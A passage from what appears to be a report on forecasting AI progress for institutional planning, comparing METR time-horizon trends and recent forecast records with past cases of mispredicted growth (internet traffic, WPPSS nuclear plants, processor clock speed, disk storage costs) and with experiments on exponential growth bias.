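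The most important assumption is that the drift is steady. METR's estimate for models since 2024 implies 5,300-fold growth over 36 months, almost three typical errors above the centre of the middle range. If growth sped up permanently in 2024, the range is too low, and the period since then is too short to calculate a new one with the same formula. A slowdown would be just as serious a problem. If horizons kept growing at the long-run pace for one year and then stopped, total growth would be 3.6-fold, below the bottom of the range.

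### Forecasting by time or by production

A planner could also base the forecast on how much of the technology the world has produced. Under *Wright's law*, based on a 1936 study of aeroplanes, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared this method with extrapolating costs over time for 51 products and technologies.

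The two methods performed similarly because cumulative production of most products grows at a fairly steady rate. Suppose a product gets 20% cheaper with every doubling of production and each doubling takes three years. Its cost then falls by about 7% a year, and both methods give the same forecast. The forecasts differ only when production speeds up or slows down. The comparison favoured the production method, since Lafond and colleagues supplied it with the true future production figures, which a real planner would have to forecast.

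Lafond and colleagues cite one earlier study that found production predicted costs far better than time did, and another that found the two about equal. They recommend forecasting from time when things continue as usual, because it is more convenient. Production is more useful for asking what would happen if a government paid for more of a technology, but only if increased production causes costs to fall. Falling costs may instead cause some of the growth in production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

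For AI it isn't even clear what should count as production. One candidate is the size of the largest training run. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that no leading company had made a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The group stressed that it was very uncertain about this. If the estimate was right, a planner who forecast from the size of training runs would have expected a stall in a year when the leading time horizon rose from about one hour to more than five.

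### How experts and surveys have done

An alternative to statistical extrapolation is to ask experts, but their forecasts are usually harder to check. Farmer and Lafond mention one case with a long record, in which forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions for the next twelve months in each edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, a hit rate of 48%. The forecasters graded themselves. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the predicted events were, since forecasters can score highly by predicting only likely ones. At that rate, a plan that needs two independent predictions to come true would fail about three times in four.

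In a larger test, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
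| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores while the survey was open, so some respondents had newer figures to work from. The median forecast was close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents who explained their low forecasts on Cybench argued only that the test was hard, without extrapolating the existing trend.

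Their forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. They predicted about half the companies' actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Revenue, a rough measure of how widely AI is used, grew almost fivefold in a year when many respondents assumed it would double or triple. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so general pessimism about AI can't explain why their revenue forecasts were too low.

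Nobody can yet check longer-range forecasts this way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge how reliable its methods are. They report that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A university planning a building for 2045 should give such a date very little weight.

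### Recent AI forecasts, too high and too low

When AI capability grows quickly, a large error in its predicted level can mean a fairly small error in the predicted date. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fast case was too high by a factor of 3.5. But the following February, METR estimated a model's time horizon at about 12 hours, so a planner who had believed the fast case would have been roughly half a year early.

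Cotra, who came third among the 421 survey participants, then made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance that the result would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours.

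The original range was not unusually narrow. With the middle assumption about shocks, the random-walk calculation gives a 60% range of 11 to 34 hours for the same date and puts the chance of more than 100 hours below 1%. If Cotra's revised guess is right, the model missed by more than the original forecast did. METR's tasks at the time were too short to confirm such a figure.

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI progress through 2027 in enough detail to check against events. Within a year, its forecasts had proved too high on some measures and too low on others. In early 2026, AI Futures Project judged that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18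 billion.

The overall grade depends on how one averages the results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the group's model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it had shown readers, which contained an error. An institution that had planned from the graph would have expected faster progress than occurred, even though the underlying model was about right.

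By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The new estimate rests mainly on METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, and the group called its investigation of why the model failed highly preliminary.

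Naam compared the same scenario with how AI performs on real work inside companies and found the scenario far too optimistic. At 80% success, the horizons in the original scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. AI can be ahead of schedule on research at Anthropic and far behind on everyday tasks elsewhere, because the measures are different. A tax agency has more reason to care about performance on everyday tasks.

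Another forecast from early 2026 was that growth in horizons would slow that year from its recent rate of about tenfold a year, then return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. Growth had been fast partly because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Companies would be unable to keep expanding this training so quickly once it used a large share of the available computing power. The forecast also included the possibility that progress would speed up instead.

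So far METR's results don't show the slowdown, either in the November tests that Newsroom America summarised or in the Anthropic assessment, though Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal work suggest a slowdown. The forecast extends through 2027, so its argument about computing power may still prove right, even though its timing looks wrong for 2026.

An institution that waits for the data to show a break in the trend may wait a long time. If the pace of growth in the illustration halved at the end of 2025, growth over the next three years would be about 7-fold instead of 48-fold, which is still inside the 80% range of 6-fold to 390-fold. A planner in late 2028 could not tell from the total alone whether the slowdown was lasting or due to chance. By then, a system ordered in 2025 with a three-year lead time would already be in use.

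## Cases in which institutions built for growth that slowed

Telecommunications companies, electric utilities, chip makers and archives have all relied on a trend that ended too soon for their plans to work. In each case, someone had already published figures or calculations that cast doubt on the plan, often years before its failure became obvious.

### Internet traffic, 1995 to 2001

In the late 1990s, carriers laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that many people believed was doubling every three or four months. In *Internet growth*, a paper from AT&T's research laboratory, Andrew Odlyzko traced this belief to 1995 and 1996, when traffic did grow that fast. Before and after those two years, traffic on the main long-distance links in the US roughly doubled every year.

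The table's figures come from Odlyzko's slide deck *Internet growth myths*. Those up to 1994 are measurements, and the later ones are extrapolations from limited evidence.

| December | US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 4.4-fold |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 3.7-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 3- to 5-fold |
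| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | About 4-fold |

Traffic that grows 92-fold in two years doubles every 3.7 months. A carrier that assumed this pace would hold from the end of 1996 to the end of 2000 would have expected traffic to grow about 8,500-fold, but it grew between 13-fold and 23-fold.

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days survived partly because people took a statement about one company's network capacity as a forecast of demand across the internet. Odlyzko pointed out in *Re* (2010) that a US Department of Commerce white paper repeated the estimate in April 1998, citing UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. In another message titled *Re* (2010), Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network.

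Carriers and investors acted on forecasts of rapid growth in internet traffic. In late 2000 the head of Level 3 Communications, which was building a large fibre network, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand. A national network took roughly two or three years to build, and over that time a forecast based on that rate could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

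#### Odlyzko's arithmetic check

Anyone could have used public figures to test the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would grow 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. The backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the start of that period, so it would have carried about 240 million terabytes a month at the end. Divided among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that is 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night.

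Most users at the time had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second. They were typically online for less than an hour a day and received about 5,000 bits per second while connected, which averages to about 200 bits per second over the whole day. The claim therefore required over 7,000 times as much traffic as a typical modem user generated. Offices and universities had faster lines, but many of these carried at most 1.5 million bits per second for the whole institution.

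The same test works for capacity. The 1994 backbone had slightly more capacity than two cross-country lines of 45 million bits per second each. If it had grown 17 million-fold, it would have equalled more than 600,000 lines of 2.5 billion bits per second each, far more than all the fibre in the ground could carry.

Full lines partly explain why traffic was growing slowly in 1997, when equipment makers and local telephone companies could not keep up with demand. But when the Swiss university network, SWITCH, tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the US at the end of 1998, traffic growth rose only briefly. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic on the link grew 88% a year while capacity grew 165% a year, so users were not simply filling whatever capacity the network provided.

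#### Who knew, and why they kept quiet

Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published their estimate of yearly doubling in October 1998. Years later, Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed during the boom and summarised the replies in *off-topic*. Engineers at small or new companies had tended to believe the fast rate, because their own traffic was growing so quickly. One recalled 1,000-fold growth in two years. Experienced engineers at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but did not say so in public.

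Some stayed silent out of loyalty to colleagues at UUNET. Managers at Genuity, another large provider, feared that reporting slower growth would make people think the company was losing customers. The myth was also useful inside companies, because nobody looked closely at expansion plans when the internet was supposedly growing so fast. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year while AT&T's researchers were publishing an estimate that it only doubled. Odlyzko corrected AT&T's managers at the end of 2000. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling, but many of the managers seemed disappointed because a falling share had been a better argument for a larger budget.

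Outsiders had little data to check these statements against. Public measurements of the backbone ended when the US government stopped funding it, and providers rarely released their own. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, the true growth rate took five years to emerge, through sales of equipment and bandwidth.

The overbuilding left large amounts of fibre unused and contributed to many bankruptcies. UUNET's parent company, WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002, though accounting fraud played a large part. The spending on spare conduits kept its value better than the rest. Carriers had commonly laid four conduits and put fibre through only one, and at least some later used the empty ones for better fibre.

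#### Planning for a doubling every year

Growth of 100% a year was still far faster than the roughly 10% a year of telephone traffic, and Odlyzko argued that it made the old ways of planning useless. Companies were still selling capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts. After three years of yearly doubling, a customer would need eight times the original capacity. It would then have to lease a much larger link, and keeping the small one as well would be more trouble than it was worth. The contract was therefore useful for only about three years, and Odlyzko advised customers to write off its cost over that time.

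Odlyzko also advised carriers to keep their networks simple, because simple networks are cheaper to upgrade and need less skilled labour. Buying more capacity than necessary can cost less than carefully managing a full link. If traffic doubles every year, it would fill a 25% surplus in about four months, but if traffic stopped growing, the surplus would never be used.

For an institution buying AI, the 25-year contract is the more useful part of the case, because even a customer who knew the true growth rate and ignored the myth would have made a poor purchase by signing it. The 1995–96 spurt also resembles METR's estimate for AI time horizons since 2024, a doubling about every three months based on roughly two years of data. The resemblance is a reason to compare any recent rate with the longer record before signing a long contract, though it does not make a slowdown in AI more likely.

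### Electricity demand after 1973

Assuming the wrong growth rate can be expensive even when growth is slow. For decades before 1973, US electricity demand grew by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years, and utilities ordered power stations to match. Demand then slowed, and utilities eventually cancelled every nuclear reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

The best-documented failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), an agency through which local public utilities in Washington State planned five nuclear plants. Utilities in the Pacific Northwest had expected consumption to keep growing 7% a year through the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). Consumption grew only 4% a year, and forecasters then expected 2% a year for the next two decades. Demand in 1980 was therefore about a quarter lower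 than planned. With 2% growth after that, demand in 1990 would be less than half what 7% growth would have produced.

Eighty-eight utilities signed contracts for WPPSS plants 4 and 5 in July 1976. WPPSS expected to finish the plants in 1982 and 1984, so the planned lead time was six to eight years. The contracts were "take-or-pay", meaning the utilities owed their share of the costs even if the plants never produced electricity. One month after the utilities signed, WPPSS announced the first cost increase, of $540 million.

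Rising costs then helped slow the growth in demand. The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold wholesale power in the region, had agreed to cover most of the costs of the first three plants and passed them on in its rates. Its average wholesale price rose fourfold between 1979 and 1983, and customers used less electricity than the planners had expected. The forecasters had assumed that people would keep using more electricity whatever it cost.

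#### Warnings before the contracts

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body that Congress set up in 1980, describes how several forecasts could appear to confirm each other. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities, which sent them to an industry committee. The committee added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville. Some of the other utilities guessed, and most forecasters extended the growth of the last two or three years in a straight line.

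To settle a lawsuit over the plants, Seattle commissioned an independent study, *Energy 1990*, which appeared in January 1976. It found that conservation could greatly reduce the need for new plants, and that customers would use less electricity as prices rose. The city council refused to join plants 4 and 5 in July, the month the 88 utilities signed. A consultant working for Bonneville had also just found that saving electricity could be up to six times cheaper than producing it with nuclear plants, but Bonneville did not release the report until October.

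In January 1982 WPPSS abandoned plants 4 and 5. Washington's supreme court ruled in June 1983 that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts, and WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds that August. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (1988) called it the largest default of publicly issued securities in the country's history. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

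Besides slow demand, WPPSS faced expensive changes because builders were still designing the plants as they built them. It also borrowed to pay interest on earlier loans, and by March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for plants 4 and 5 went to interest. But without the inflated forecasts, it would have had much less reason to start these two plants. WPPSS finished only plant 2 of the five. Bonneville remained responsible for the debt on the unfinished plants 1 and 3, and paid about $87 million towards it in 2020. It will not clear the debt on the first three plants until 2044.

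### Processor speed in the 2000s

A computer processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Intel's processors went from 5 million steps per second (5 megahertz) in 1979 to 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz) in 2004, as Gruener reported in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. In October 2004 Intel dropped its planned 4-gigahertz chip and said it would stay at 3.8 gigahertz for the foreseeable future, according to The Register (2004).

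Many organisations relied on processors getting steadily faster. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes how software developers designed programs that needed more computing power than customers could yet afford, expecting faster processors to make up the difference. Existing programs also ran faster on each new generation of processors without being rewritten. By the council's estimate, single-processor performance grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and only about twofold per decade afterwards. By 2010, processors were about ten times slower than the old trend implied.

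#### Why the speed stopped rising

Until then, smaller transistors had allowed engineers to raise the clock speed without making chips much hotter. Suppose they shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor *k*, typically 1.4. They can fit *k*² as many switches into the same area and run each one *k* times faster. Each switch uses 1/*k*³ as much energy every time it changes. The heat from each square millimetre therefore changes by

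*k*² × *k* × 1/*k*³ = 1

so it stays the same. Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out this relationship in 1974.

The voltage could not keep falling, however. A transistor needs a voltage barrier to block the current when it is off, and some electrons always have enough energy to cross the barrier. Every reduction of 100 millivolts in the barrier lets through about ten times as much current, as the National Research Council explains. The leak was negligible when the barrier stood at about 800 millivolts, but by the early 2000s it made up a noticeable share of a chip's power. Engineers then had to stop lowering the voltage at anything like the old pace. At constant voltage, the energy per change falls only by a factor of *k*, and the heat from each square millimetre becomes

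*k*² × *k* × 1/*k* = *k*²

which is about double with every generation. Fans and metal heat sinks can remove only about 130 watts from a chip, and designers had already come close to this limit by raising clock speeds faster than the shrinking transistors alone allowed.

#### A warning and a bold forecast

Intel's own experts had foreseen the problem. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) showed that power use would become impossibly high if chip design continued as before. Gelsinger, then in charge of processor architecture at Intel, warned that chips on this path would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). Yet Gelsinger's paper also forecast processors of 20 to 30 gigahertz by 2010, at least five times the speed at which Intel stopped.

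The high forecast was less careless than it now looks. In 1989 Intel predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at more than 250 megahertz. Many people considered this bold, but the actual speed was several times higher. Engineers had also overcome an earlier heat problem in the 1980s by changing the type of circuit, and anyone who had expected growth to end then would have missed two more decades of it.

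Intel limited its own loss because it had an alternative, putting several processors on one chip, which Gelsinger's paper had already proposed. In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its next Pentium design, and brought forward its two-processor chips by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. Much of the remaining burden fell on software developers and their customers. A program gains from several processors only if programmers can divide its work among them, and the National Research Council found in 2011 that programmers still had no good general method for doing this.

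The number of transistors per chip kept growing while the speed that many programs depended on almost stopped improving, so a planner who checked only Moore's law would have missed the slowdown. By then, even the chip industry's shared roadmaps forecast that clock speeds would at most double each decade.

### Disk storage and the cost of keeping data

Libraries and archives relied on the falling price of hard disks. For about 30 years, the cost of storing a given amount of data had fallen by 30% to 40% a year, a trend often called Kryder's law. Each new set of disks would cost much less than the last, so an archive that could afford to keep a file for a few years could afford to keep it almost indefinitely.

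Some institutions considered charging for storage on this basis. In 2010 Princeton University described a service that would take a single payment of twice the initial cost and keep the data forever. A simple calculation shows when this could work. If disks last four years and their price falls by a fraction *r* each year, the total cost of all present and future disks, as a multiple of the first set, is

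1 / (1 − (1 − *r*)⁴)

If prices fall 30% a year, the total is 1.3 times the initial cost. It rises to 1.7 times at 20%, 2.9 times at 10% and 5.4 times at 5%. Twice the initial cost is enough only if prices fall by about 16% a year or more. The formula leaves out interest on the unspent money, which would lower the total, and electricity and staff, which would raise it.

David Rosenthal of Stanford University Libraries and colleagues built a fuller model in *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (2012). It follows a unit of data for 100 years as the archive moves it to new disks, pays the running costs and earns interest at rates that vary as they did over the previous 20 years. By running the model many times, they could find how much money an archive needed at the start to have, for example, a 98% chance of not running out.

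Rosenthal explained in *Talk at FAST BoF* (2014) that storing three copies would cost about $1,000 per terabyte if prices fell at the historical rate, and that the exact rate made little difference. If prices fell by less than 20% a year, the cost rose quickly, and at 10% it had doubled. Archives were thus moving from a period when a poor forecast hardly mattered to one when they needed an accurate forecast and had little hope of getting one. Rosenthal and colleagues warned that nobody had checked this early model against real budgets, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

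#### Why prices stopped falling so fast

Disk makers were having trouble fitting more data onto each disk, and their next technology, which heats the surface with a laser while writing, was due by early 2010. Seagate did not ship such drives in quantity until early 2025, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (Rosenthal, 2026). Data per unit of disk area has grown by only about 11% a year since about 2010.

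In 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity to make hard disks, and prices almost doubled. In mid-2012 they were still higher than before the flood. By then mergers had left two companies with more than 85% of the market, and both had sharply raised their profit margins. The flood was a temporary shock, but prices did not return to the old trend because competition and technical progress had weakened too.

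University libraries had few ways to adjust. Most had annual budgets, could not carry money over to the next year and could not borrow to buy equipment. They could not have paid more upfront for longer-lasting storage, even if it had cost less over five years. Rosenthal projected in 2014 that an institution spending 5% of its computing budget on storage would need more than the whole budget in ten years. The projection assumed that the institution's data would grow by 60% a year, another exponential trend that might not last.

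Some planners kept using the old growth rate long after growth had slowed. Rosenthal (2019) criticised a cost model that still assumed the capacity of new disks would grow by more than 30% a year. That assumption was based on an average since 2005, which included several years of fast growth before the slowdown. By the model's own figures, capacity had grown by only about 23% a year since 2011. The Open Planets Foundation's *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model* likewise complained that too many archive plans assumed storage costs would fall forever. A long average can hide a lasting change in trend, even though Farmer and Lafond found that longer records usually improve forecasts.

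Disk prices have been rising, partly because AI companies need so much storage. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (Rosenthal, 2025) reports that delivery times for large drives had grown to more than a year by September 2025. Prices have since risen by 46% on average, according to *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent* (Tom's Hardware). In the 2012 model, a price rise does the most damage when prices had been falling slowly and the archive's disks are due for replacement, which is the position of an archive that has to replace its disks now.

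### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. US radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. If programmes had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, hospitals would have had almost no newly trained radiologists from about 2021.

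Radiology programmes kept admitting trainees. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that they offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates for radiologists were also at a record high. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that his prediction had been only about image analysis, and that it was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

AI got much better at reading medical images during those years. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and oversee scans, and hospitals need more radiologists when they order more scans. Acting on the advice would have meant extrapolating too far even without any slowdown in the technology, because progress on one task did not carry over to the whole job. The 2025 figures show how the first nine years turned out, but they are weaker evidence about what the job will be like for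 someone who starts training now and finishes in the 2030s.

### Different causes, different warning signs

The growth in these cases slowed for different reasons, so a planner would have had to look for different evidence.

| Cause | Where it mattered | Evidence to look for | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Clock speed, and partly disk density | Heat, power or size if the trend continued | Clock speed almost stopped rising; transistor counts kept growing |
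| Price shock | Electricity, and disks after the floods | How much customers cut back, and how many suppliers remain | Neither soon returned to its old trend |
| Brief spurt taken for a trend | Internet traffic | Growth rates before the spurt, and use per person | Traffic went back to doubling every year |
| Saturated demand | Partly internet traffic and electricity | Whether customers use new capacity when they get it | Spare capacity built up |

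Saturated demand alone did not cause any of these breaks. Internet traffic kept doubling every year, but capacity grew faster, and the Northwest's electricity use kept growing through the 1970s, though more slowly than planned.

The forecast that AI time horizons will go back to doubling every seven months depends on recent progress being a spurt, like the one in internet traffic. A shortage of electricity or chips could act more like a physical limit or a price shock, in which case the earlier growth rate would be a poor guide to what comes next.

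These cases can't show how often growth slows after an institution has committed money, because people remember and study them for being expensive failures. A bank that bought computers in 1980 on the assumption that they would keep getting faster was right for more than 20 years, but successes like that rarely become case studies. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would need a list of commitments compiled before anyone knew the results. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts came closer to this, but they measured forecast errors rather than losses and over-represented technologies whose costs fell.

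## Experiments and cases in which growth was underestimated

When people extend an exponentially growing series by eye, they usually guess far too low because they treat the curve as closer to a straight line than it is. Psychologists call this *exponential growth bias*. An institution with this bias would underestimate growth, the opposite of the mistake the fibre companies and WPPSS made.

### The first experiments

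Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people an index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to guess its value in a later year if the growth continued. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer for five years later is 22,026.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the 1975 results with a simple model. If a series really multiplies by e^*b* each year, people continue it as if it multiplied by

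*α* × e^(*βb*)

where *β* is the share of the exponent they take into account and *α* is their general willingness to give large numbers. For most people *β* was about 0.2 when they saw a table and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example above, *b* is 1. A person with *β* = 0.2 and *α* = 1 would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and answer about 400, which is less than 2% of the correct figure.

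People did much better when Timmers and Wagenaar gave them falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after five more years. In this test of 35 students, the typical *β* rose to between 0.5 and 0.7, and the best quarter of those who predicted a value got it about right. In a falling series, most of the change has already happened in the part people can see, and the answer can't go below zero. The tax agency could use this by tracking the cost of answering one letter rather than the number of letters it can answer for a fixed sum.

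People can underestimate growth more when they see more data points. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students the same period of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Forecasts from seven numbers were about a third as high as those from three, which were already far too low. The extra numbers probably lowered the forecasts because they made the gaps between neighbouring numbers smaller, so the growth looked gentler. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records improve statistical forecasts, so an institution should calculate forecasts from its data instead of estimating them by eye.

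### The bias with time, money and a calculator

The students in these experiments had 20 or 30 seconds for each question, far less time than an institution has to set a budget. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, gave 569 American adults a week to answer questions about investments, paid them for accuracy and let them use any help they liked. One question asked what $100 would be worth after growing by 10% in each of 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, but someone who forgets that interest also earns interest would say $300.

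Levy and Tasoff scored each person's accuracy, here called *a*, from 0 for ignoring compounding completely to 1 for getting it right. For an interest rate *i* over *T* periods, a person with accuracy *a* believes that each dollar will grow to

(1 + *ai*)^*T* + (1 − *a*)*iT*

The median participant had an accuracy of 0.6 and would therefore expect about $401. About a third ignored compounding completely, and 96% underestimated it to some degree. Older and better-educated people did no better, and neither did the 185 people who saw a graph of $100 growing over time.

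Among the participants with known assets, estimating compound growth accurately was also associated with 55% to 90% more savings than ignoring compounding completely, after controlling for income, education, age and other characteristics. This correlation doesn't show that teaching people about compounding would make them richer. *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy*, based on a representative sample of Swedish adults, found less bias among people who knew more about finance, and warned that studies which don't account for this knowledge may misjudge the link between the bias and household finances.

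### Asking when instead of how much

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested whether wording could reduce people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In March 2020, while Swiss universities were closed because of COVID-19, they gave 459 students a problem about a made-up epidemic that started with 974 cases. Each student saw one of four versions of the problem and was not supposed to use a calculator.

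| How the question described growth | What it asked | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

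The medians for cases and days are not directly comparable, because a small error in days corresponds to a very large one in cases. The shares in the last column, which can be compared, show that doubling times and questions about dates both helped, although knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it.

Students did even worse when asked how many cases would be avoided over 30 days if daily growth slowed from 26% to 9%. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600. The median rose to 82,000 when growth was expressed as doubling times, and when students were asked instead how many days the country would gain, their median answer was 50, which was correct. A budget committee choosing between two forecasts of AI progress has a similar problem, because it also has to judge how much difference the growth rate makes.

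It may help the committee to ask when AI will be able to do tasks of a given length. METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2023 imply very different growth over 36 months. But starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025, AI would reach 40-hour tasks in about 19 months at the slower doubling time and 12 or 13 months at the faster one. If the institution needs only 40 hours and its lead time is three years, both forecasts support the same purchase.

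Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* that correcting people's misperceptions of growth can also change their opinions about what to do. They told American participants how many coronavirus cases there were and that the number was doubling every three days. One group guessed the total after 15 days directly, while the other first guessed the totals for every third day in between. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members were more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown.

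Guessing in steps had not helped in Wagenaar's earlier experiments, where people applied the same low growth factor at every step. But those participants had to work out the growth rate themselves, whereas Lammers and colleagues supplied the doubling time and chose steps to match it. They also suggest that people were more willing to learn because the virus threatened them personally. Without such a threat, a committee discussing software contracts may be less attentive.

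Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, like METR's. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scattered data and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth. However, *Highlights in psychology*, an editorial on recent research, describes a study in which people made more mistakes when describing a chart with a logarithmic scale, but formed wrong expectations about the future from ordinary scales. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems. A planner could show the logarithmic chart and write the expected values beside it in hours or pounds.

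### What this means for organisations with analysts

An analyst with a spreadsheet can continue Wagenaar and Sagaria's series to 22,026 in seconds, but someone else may make the decision. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) distinguishes mistakes in arithmetic, which a calculator can fix, from mistakes in understanding the problem. In the paper's experiment, the amount people would pay for help with arithmetic had little to do with how much it helped them. Managers who misjudge the value of help in the same way could fail to consult good analysts, or could lower a correct forecast because it looked too high.

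Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households more prone to underestimating exponential growth borrowed more and saved less, but also seemed to benefit more from financial advice. We don't know whether the same is true of a ministry or a university, because these studies tested individuals rather than teams with models, reviewers and a budget to defend.

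The experiments also leave out the hardest part of a planner's job, which is deciding whether to believe the growth rate. They can only show that people misjudge the consequences of a rate they are given. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth would continue "uninhibited", so any low answer was wrong, but no planner can be sure that growth will continue that way. In 1998, a manager who heard that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days and instinctively planned for much less would have been closer to the truth than one who correctly calculated the growth from that rate.

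Specialists may therefore forecast too low without having the bias. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in forecasting contests that began in 2021, professional forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and AI experts underestimated it even more. They may have understood exponential growth but expected the tests to be harder than they were.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

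The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade despite having specialists and detailed computer models. Its yearly *World Energy Outlook* describes how energy use and supply might develop over the following decades.

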